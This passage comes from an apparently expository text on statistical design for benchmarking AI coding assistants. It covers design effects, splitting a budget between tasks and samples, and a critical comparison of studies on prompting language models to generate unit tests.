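Qiu (2026) measured this effect on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, contains school mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small Qwen model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The intraclass correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so the formula gives a design effect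 of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, which means the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Rewriting one sorting task in ten ways probably adds just as little information.

Real software tasks from the same project have much less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 tasks from 12 projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from all 500. Part of this effect arose because some projects have harder tasks than others.

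Resampling whole projects does not give reliable intervals when a benchmark has very few of them. Qiu found that with two projects, 95% intervals built this way contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because there was nothing to resample. Information about differences between projects then has to come from another source. When Qiu estimated the correlation from ten other agents' public results and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, they contained the true score about 94% of the time.

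The same public results can help with planning. Data from ten agents predicted to within 3% how much using fewer projects would increase the standard deviation for a typical new agent, as long as the tasks came from two or more projects. The simple design effect formula was less accurate because it assumes an unlimited number of projects, while SWE-bench has only 12. Individual agents differed considerably from the typical one, so a team should recalculate the correlation once it has its own results.

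### Dividing a budget between tasks and repetitions

If new tasks cost nothing, one sample for each of many tasks would give the most precise score. But someone has to find or write each task, its reference implementation and its tests. Zhou and colleagues include this cost in a formula for the best number of samples per task:

R = √( (μ_w / σ_b²) × (c_p / c_g) )

Here *c_p* is the cost of preparing a task and *c_g* is the cost of obtaining and grading one sample. Repeated sampling is more useful when tasks are expensive to prepare or when attempts at the same task vary widely.

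The next table applies the formula with ρ = 0.59. Every row has the same budget as twelve tasks with 50 samples each, and the last column compares the standard error with that of the original design.

| Cost of preparing a task | Best samples per task | Tasks within the budget | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as 5 samples | 2 | 94 | 41% |
| As much as 25 samples | 4 | 31 | 67% |
| As much as 100 samples | 8 | 16 | 90% |

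Fifty samples per algorithm was therefore far more than precision required, unless preparing an algorithm took as many resources as generating several thousand samples. The exact number matters little near the ideal value. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, using five runs instead of the ideal 16 made the interval only 1.3% wider.

At least some tasks need two or more samples, because experimenters can't separate a task's difficulty from luck with only one. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per task. In their data, a pilot on half of the problems estimated ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Experimenters can put this estimate into the formula before collecting more samples.

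The number of tasks an experiment needs depends on the smallest difference it is meant to detect. It needs roughly 8 × (s/d)² tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two assistants at the 5% significance level, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the assistants on individual tasks. If *s* is 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 50 tasks and a 5-point difference takes 200. With the same *s*, 12 tasks are enough only for differences of about 20 points or more.

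*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a diagnosis of each software failure helps agents fix it. The study used most of its runs to cover many tasks rather than to repeat the same ones. Five agents, each with two models, attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite once with the diagnosis and once without it, for a total of 6,000 attempts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the diagnosis raised the share of solved tasks from 48.5% to 70.9%. In a separate check with repeated runs, every run with the diagnosis solved significantly more tasks than every run without it.

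Sampling each task many times makes sense when the results only need to apply to those tasks. For example, a company that wants an assistant for the same 20 routine jobs every week does not need to generalise to other jobs. Each additional sample makes the company's comparison more precise, and 50 samples per job also show how often the assistant fails at a job it can usually do.

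## Comparing prompting approaches

The same assistant can write better or worse tests depending on the prompt. An experimenter who compares prompting approaches can vary five things:

- the wording, from one sentence to a page of instructions
- examples: a zero-shot prompt has none, and a few-shot prompt includes a handful of finished tests
- requested reasoning: a chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to work in steps before it writes code, and a tree-of-thoughts prompt tells it to explore several lines of reasoning and drop the weak ones
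- supplied code, which may be only the method names, or the method under test, or its whole class
- feedback, such as compiler errors from an earlier attempt

Experimenters need to vary a prompt's wording separately from the information it supplies. Suppose the prompt "Write tests for `fee(weight)`" leads to 60% coverage, and a prompt that adds a page of testing advice and the code of `fee` leads to 90%. The advice may have done nothing. To find out, the experimenter also needs to try the short prompt with the code and the advice prompt without the code. If both prompts with the code reach 90% and both without it stay at 60%, only the code made a difference.

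Experiments on feedback need a separate control, because a model that receives error messages also gets another attempt. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a survey, describes researchers who sent ChatGPT the compiler's messages until its tests compiled. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (Chudic and Çalıklı, 2026) reports that ChatTester, a similar tool, raised the share of correct tests from 22.3% to 41%. A second attempt without error messages might have achieved part of that gain, so a fair comparison gives every approach the same number of attempts.

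### Supplying the code in the twelve-algorithm experiment

Beer and colleagues used three prompts to generate tests. The two that supplied code had the same wording, but the description-only prompt was worded differently because it had to list the methods in words. Any difference between its results and the others' could therefore come from the small change in wording or the large change in information, though the information is much more likely to be the cause.

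In Python, test coverage was more than 20 percentage points lower when the prompt didn't include the code, and the difference was significant for both assistants. ChatGPT averaged 85.9% over the three prompting approaches and no approach exceeded 98%, so its average without the code was probably between 62% and 73%.

Test correctness hardly moved. Adding up both assistants and both languages gives these totals:

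| Prompt | Correct suites out of 480 |
|---|---|
| Description only | 182 (37.9%) |
| Reference implementation supplied | 183 (38.1%) |
| Assistant's own code supplied | 193 (40.2%) |

The differences between prompting approaches were not statistically significant in any of the four tests, one for each assistant and language (p between 0.14 and 0.48). A moderate effect could still exist because each test had only 120 suites per approach. Even if we treat the suites as independent, the margin of error for a difference between two approaches is about 12 points.

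A test writer who cannot see the code covers less of it because the code may contain cases that the description omits. Suppose an implementation of `fee` also rejects weights of zero or less and adds a surcharge above 30 kilograms. Someone who knows only the function's name and parameter might test 3 and 12 kilograms and miss both cases. Seeing the code would help them choose inputs to test each `if`.

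Tests written without seeing the code can also call it in the wrong way. For example, a test that guesses the wrong format for an edge in Kruskal's algorithm may crash within the first few lines. This could explain why coverage rose but correctness did not when the code was supplied. The code shows the model how to call the function, so the test runs most of the function, but the model still has to work out the right answer.

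In Java, coverage stayed below 60% with every approach. The supplied code would have had less to improve in Java for two reasons. The Java prompts already specified most names and types, and the experimenters repaired by hand tests that failed to compile because an argument had the wrong type. In Python, a test with that mistake runs and crashes. Beer and colleagues also averaged Java coverage over inner classes, which may have hidden an effect.

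### Five techniques on older models

The largest early comparison of prompting techniques, *LLMs and Prompting for Unit Test Generation* (Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024), covered 690 Java classes and 216,300 tests. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B to compare zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought, tree-of-thoughts and guided tree-of-thoughts prompting. Guided tree-of-thoughts adds fixed instructions for each step of the reasoning. The researchers concluded that the correctness of the tests needed to improve.

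Chudic and Çalıklı call the differences in coverage negligible. GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting had the highest coverage, 55.64%. Few-shot prompts led to the fewest syntax violations, although Ouédraogo and colleagues used the same hand-picked example for every class. The later journal version, *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation* (2026), reports that guided tree-of-thoughts made tests more reliable and more likely to compile. All four models are obsolete, so these results are only of historical interest.

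### Documentation, code and requested reasoning

In *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation*, Walczak, Tomalak and Laskowski (2025) separately varied how much information the models received about the code and whether the prompt asked for reasoning. They wrote twelve Python methods for a shopping cart and kept them unpublished so that they would not appear in the models' training data. The models received the method signatures (names, parameters and types), the signatures with documentation, or the full code with documentation. With the simple approach, the model wrote the tests directly, while with chain-of-thought it first listed the situations to test and then wrote the tests in reply to another message.

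Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote one suite for each of the six combinations:

| Average of six models | Tests that ran without error | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, simple | 83.2% | 73.8% | 44.5% |
| Signatures, chain-of-thought | 76.8% | 80.3% | 48.0% |
| Documentation added, simple | 92.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
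| Documentation added, chain-of-thought | 93.3% | 95.7% | 52.8% |
| Code added, simple | 99.2% | 91.5% | 53.8% |
| Code added, chain-of-thought | 99.7% | 96.3% | 56.8% |

(One branch was impossible to reach through the public methods, so the highest possible coverage was 98%.)

Documentation raised coverage by 20 points with the simple approach, about as much as the code had in Python for Beer and colleagues. Adding the code as well made almost no difference. The methods reject many invalid inputs, and the models presumably learned from the detailed documentation which ones to try. A fuller description might therefore have closed much of the gap in the twelve-algorithm experiment too. However, documentation made little difference when models had to write real classes themselves.

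Adding the code also seems to raise the mutation score by about 4 points, but nearly all of that comes from Gemini. Its score rose from 59% to 86% with the simple approach and from 69% to 87% with chain-of-thought. The average for the other five models went from 47.6% to 47.4% with the simple approach and from 49.6% to 50.8% with chain-of-thought. About a third of Gemini's tests failed to run when it had only the documentation, and all of them ran once it had the code, so part of its gain may come from tests that were previously unusable.

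Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average mutation score by 3 to 3.5 points at every level of information. Walczak and colleagues call the differences statistically negligible, and they are negligible compared with the large spread between models. But all six models scored higher with chain-of-thought when their scores were averaged over the three levels of information (p = 0.031 in a sign test). Chain-of-thought also increased the average response time from 55 to 158 seconds. The evidence comes from a single small program, so the gain may not carry over to other code.

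### Examples of finished tests

Chudic and Çalıklı studied which examples to put in a few-shot prompt. They had GPT-4o write tests for HumanEval and for the 100 Python classes of ClassEval, with five examples in each prompt. The examples came from people, the test generator Pynguin, or GPT-4o.

| ClassEval, randomly chosen examples | People | Pynguin | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed as written | 20.0% | 51.5% | 18.7% |
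| Tests that passed after automatic repair | 84.3% | 82.2% | 84.3% |
| Branch coverage after repair | 82.5% | 80.0% | 82.0% |

On HumanEval, between 0.6% and 6.1% of the tests passed as written, and between 76% and 81% passed after repair. The most common repair was adding a missing import of the code under test. The prompt included the instruction "the output should only include the test classes", so a model that followed it literally would omit the import. The low pass rates before repair are therefore weak evidence about GPT-4o's ability to write tests. Pynguin may have had an advantage before repair only because its examples showed how to import the code.

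After repair, the choice of examples mattered somewhat more than their source, which made little difference. Branch coverage was 85.3% with human-written tests from classes whose description and code resembled those of the class under test, compared with 82.5% for random examples. It fell to 73.9% when the examples came from the class under test itself. GPT-4o may have avoided repeating the tests in its prompt, and the coverage figure counts only the new tests, so the drop could be harmless for a developer who also keeps the old ones.

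The experiment had no zero-shot condition, so it can compare examples with each other but cannot show whether any of them worked better than a prompt without examples.

### When the best prompt depends on the model

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors, such as every prompt with every model. It can reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other.

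Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, found a large one. They took tests that expose 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and had two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o mini, write new ones. An answer counted as accurate if the completed test failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected code. The prompt contained either the incomplete test alone or the test together with the whole class (still with its bug). These are the zero-shot results:

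| Accurate answers | Test only | Test and class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 66.7% | 55.3% | −11.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2% | 73.3% | +51.1 points |
| Average | 44.4% | 64.3% | +19.9 points |

Supplying the class adds 20 points on average, but GPT-4o mini gains more than that and StarCoder gets worse. A researcher who tested only one model would have either strongly recommended supplying the class or advised against it, depending on the model. StarCoder's drop amounts to about four bugs and could be chance, but even if the class made no difference to StarCoder, its effect on GPT-4o mini would still be far larger. StarCoder leads without the class, and GPT-4o mini leads with it.

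Bodicoat and colleagues also tried few-shot, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts prompts, and concluded that the prompting technique mattered most. Average accuracy varied by 25 points across techniques, 13 across levels of supplied code and 7 across models. However, only GPT-4o mini received the chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts prompts, so the averages for those techniques don't include StarCoder. For GPT-4o mini alone, the supplied code mattered about as much as the technique, with accuracy varying by 24 points across levels of supplied code and 23 across techniques.

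The reasoning prompts averaged only around 30% here, mainly because more than half of the answers did not compile. Walczak and colleagues had found a small benefit from chain-of-thought, but they used newer models and split the work over several messages. Two experiments can use the name "chain-of-thought" for quite different prompts, so researchers need to publish the exact prompts they used.

### Four prompts and ten model configurations

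In September 2026, Al-Ahmad and colleagues published a much larger factorial experiment. They used every combination of four prompts and ten model configurations to generate tests for the 100 classes in ClassEval, producing 4,000 test suites. The configurations were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning. These companies have since released newer models.

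The researchers wrote one of the four prompts themselves, a 77-line set of instructions to analyse the class, plan the tests, and write assertions that fail if somebody changes an operator, a constant, a condition or a returned value. They adapted the other three from TestEval (30 lines), Chudic and Çalıklı (29 lines), and Ouédraogo and colleagues (18 lines).

Coverage did not distinguish the combinations, because median line and branch coverage was 100% for all of them among suites that ran. Average line coverage was above 99% for every model except Claude, whose averages went as low as 89%. With the researchers' own prompt, average mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%. Across all 40 combinations, the lowest average was 84.3%, from Claude Opus without extended thinking, using the prompt adapted from Chudic and Çalıklı.

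Executability varied far more. The best combination produced a working suite for 84 of the 100 classes and the worst for 7. Averaged over the prompts, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning succeeded on 77.8% of the classes and the two DeepSeek configurations on about 17%.

Al-Ahmad and colleagues compared the importance of models and prompts using η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in mutation scores that a factor explains. The model explained 2.2% and the prompt 0.6%, a ratio of 3.9. They conclude that model selection "dominates" prompt design, but both shares are small. About 95% of the variation came from differences between classes and between individual suites.

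The interaction between model and prompt explained 2.4% of the variation, more than either factor alone. This figure is inflated because a factor with more categories explains more by chance, and there are 40 combinations but only ten model configurations and four prompts. After subtracting the share expected by chance, the model explains about 1.7%, the interaction 1.1% and the prompt 0.4%, so how well a prompt suited a particular model mattered more than how well it did on average.

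The Claude models show this most clearly. Opus without extended thinking scored 94.3% with the researchers' prompt and 84.3% with the one adapted from Chudic and Çalıklı, while for Sonnet the same two prompts were only 0.4 points apart. In executability, the order of the prompts even reversed:

| Working suites out of 100, no extended thinking | Researchers' prompt | TestEval prompt |
|---|---|---|
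| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 24 |

A team that chose between the two prompts by testing them on Opus, then switched to Sonnet to save money, would have picked the worse prompt for Sonnet. Each combination of model and prompt was used to generate only one test suite per class, but a difference of 34 classes is too large to be chance.

### A new prompt against adapted rivals

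The researchers' own prompt had the highest mutation score in seven of the ten configurations. Researchers who test their own prompt against others know what it is meant to do, can improve it until it works, and decide how to adapt the other prompts. Three details of how they adapted the other prompts here make the comparison less even than it looks.

Al-Ahmad and colleagues write that every prompt received the same information, but the published templates differ. Their own template and the one from Chudic and Çalıklı list known edge cases and the names of the code's dependencies. The TestEval template lists only the edge cases, and the one from Ouédraogo and colleagues lists neither. The lower mutation score of the Ouédraogo prompt may therefore be due to missing information rather than wording.

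The original few-shot prompt from Chudic and Çalıklı contains a statement that examples will follow, and then the examples. The adapted version keeps the statement but omits the examples, so its poor result with Opus is not evidence against including them.

The 18-line prompt represents only one of the five techniques that Ouédraogo and colleagues compared. Al-Ahmad and colleagues also say that study evaluated 30 Python programs, but it covered 690 Java classes.

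The evaluation metric also favours the new prompt. Cosmic Ray, the mutation tool, changes operators, constants and conditions, and only the researchers' prompt includes an instruction to write tests against such changes. This is a legitimate way to improve tests if the goal is to catch faults of this kind. However, the other prompts mostly request high coverage, so they were outperformed on a goal they did not include. A fairer experiment would add the same instruction to each of them, which would also show whether the rest of the long prompt contributes anything.

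### Scores from the suites that ran

All these mutation scores cover only the suites that ran. Al-Ahmad and colleagues publish the number of working suites for each combination, so it is possible to recalculate the averages with every failed suite counted as zero:

| Prompt | Working suites out of 1,000 | Mutation score, working suites | Mutation score, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own (77 lines) | 488 | 93.2% | 45.5% |
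| TestEval (30 lines) | 521 | 91.6% | 47.7% |
| Chudic and Çalıklı (29 lines) | 519 | 91.1% | 47.3% |
| Ouédraogo and colleagues (18 lines) | 571 | 91.8% | 52.4% |

Counting failed test suites moves the longest prompt from first place to last, 7 points behind the shortest. It also changes the order of the models. DeepSeek Chat has the highest average among working suites, 94.6%, but drops to 17% when failures count, while GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning drops from 90.7% to 71%.

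Many failures had little to do with testing skill. The prompts specified the import line, which for some classes had the class name capitalized incorrectly. Most of the Claude models' failures came from copying that line as instructed. Correcting the template would probably have raised their executability considerably and might have changed how the prompts ranked. The results therefore support choosing a model for reliable execution before adjusting the prompt less strongly than they appear to. Suites that exceeded the time limit for mutation testing also counted as failures, which puts long and thorough suites at a disadvantage.

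The averages for working suites also cover different sets of classes, which distorts some comparisons. With the researchers' prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 93.3% without reasoning and 90.2% with it, an apparent loss of 3.1 points. But reasoning raised the number of working suites from 46 to 78. On the 41 classes where both configurations had a working suite, the loss was only 1.4 points. The other 37 suites written with reasoning averaged about 88%, which lowered the average with reasoning, although the configuration without reasoning produced nothing usable for most of those classes.

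Comparing the models with people also requires caution, because the models' scores come from different and usually smaller sets of classes than the human score. ClassEval's human-written suites ran for 82 classes and killed 88.3% of the mutants, less than most of the models' averages. Al-Ahmad and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models wrote better tests.

In their significance tests, Al-Ahmad and colleagues compared each pair of configurations only on the classes both shared. After Holm's correction, 81 of 703 comparisons between combinations were significant, and 75 of those involved a Claude model. When few test suites run, this method leaves too few classes to compare. With the researchers' prompt, the two DeepSeek configurations shared only four classes, which was not enough to show whether reasoning helped.
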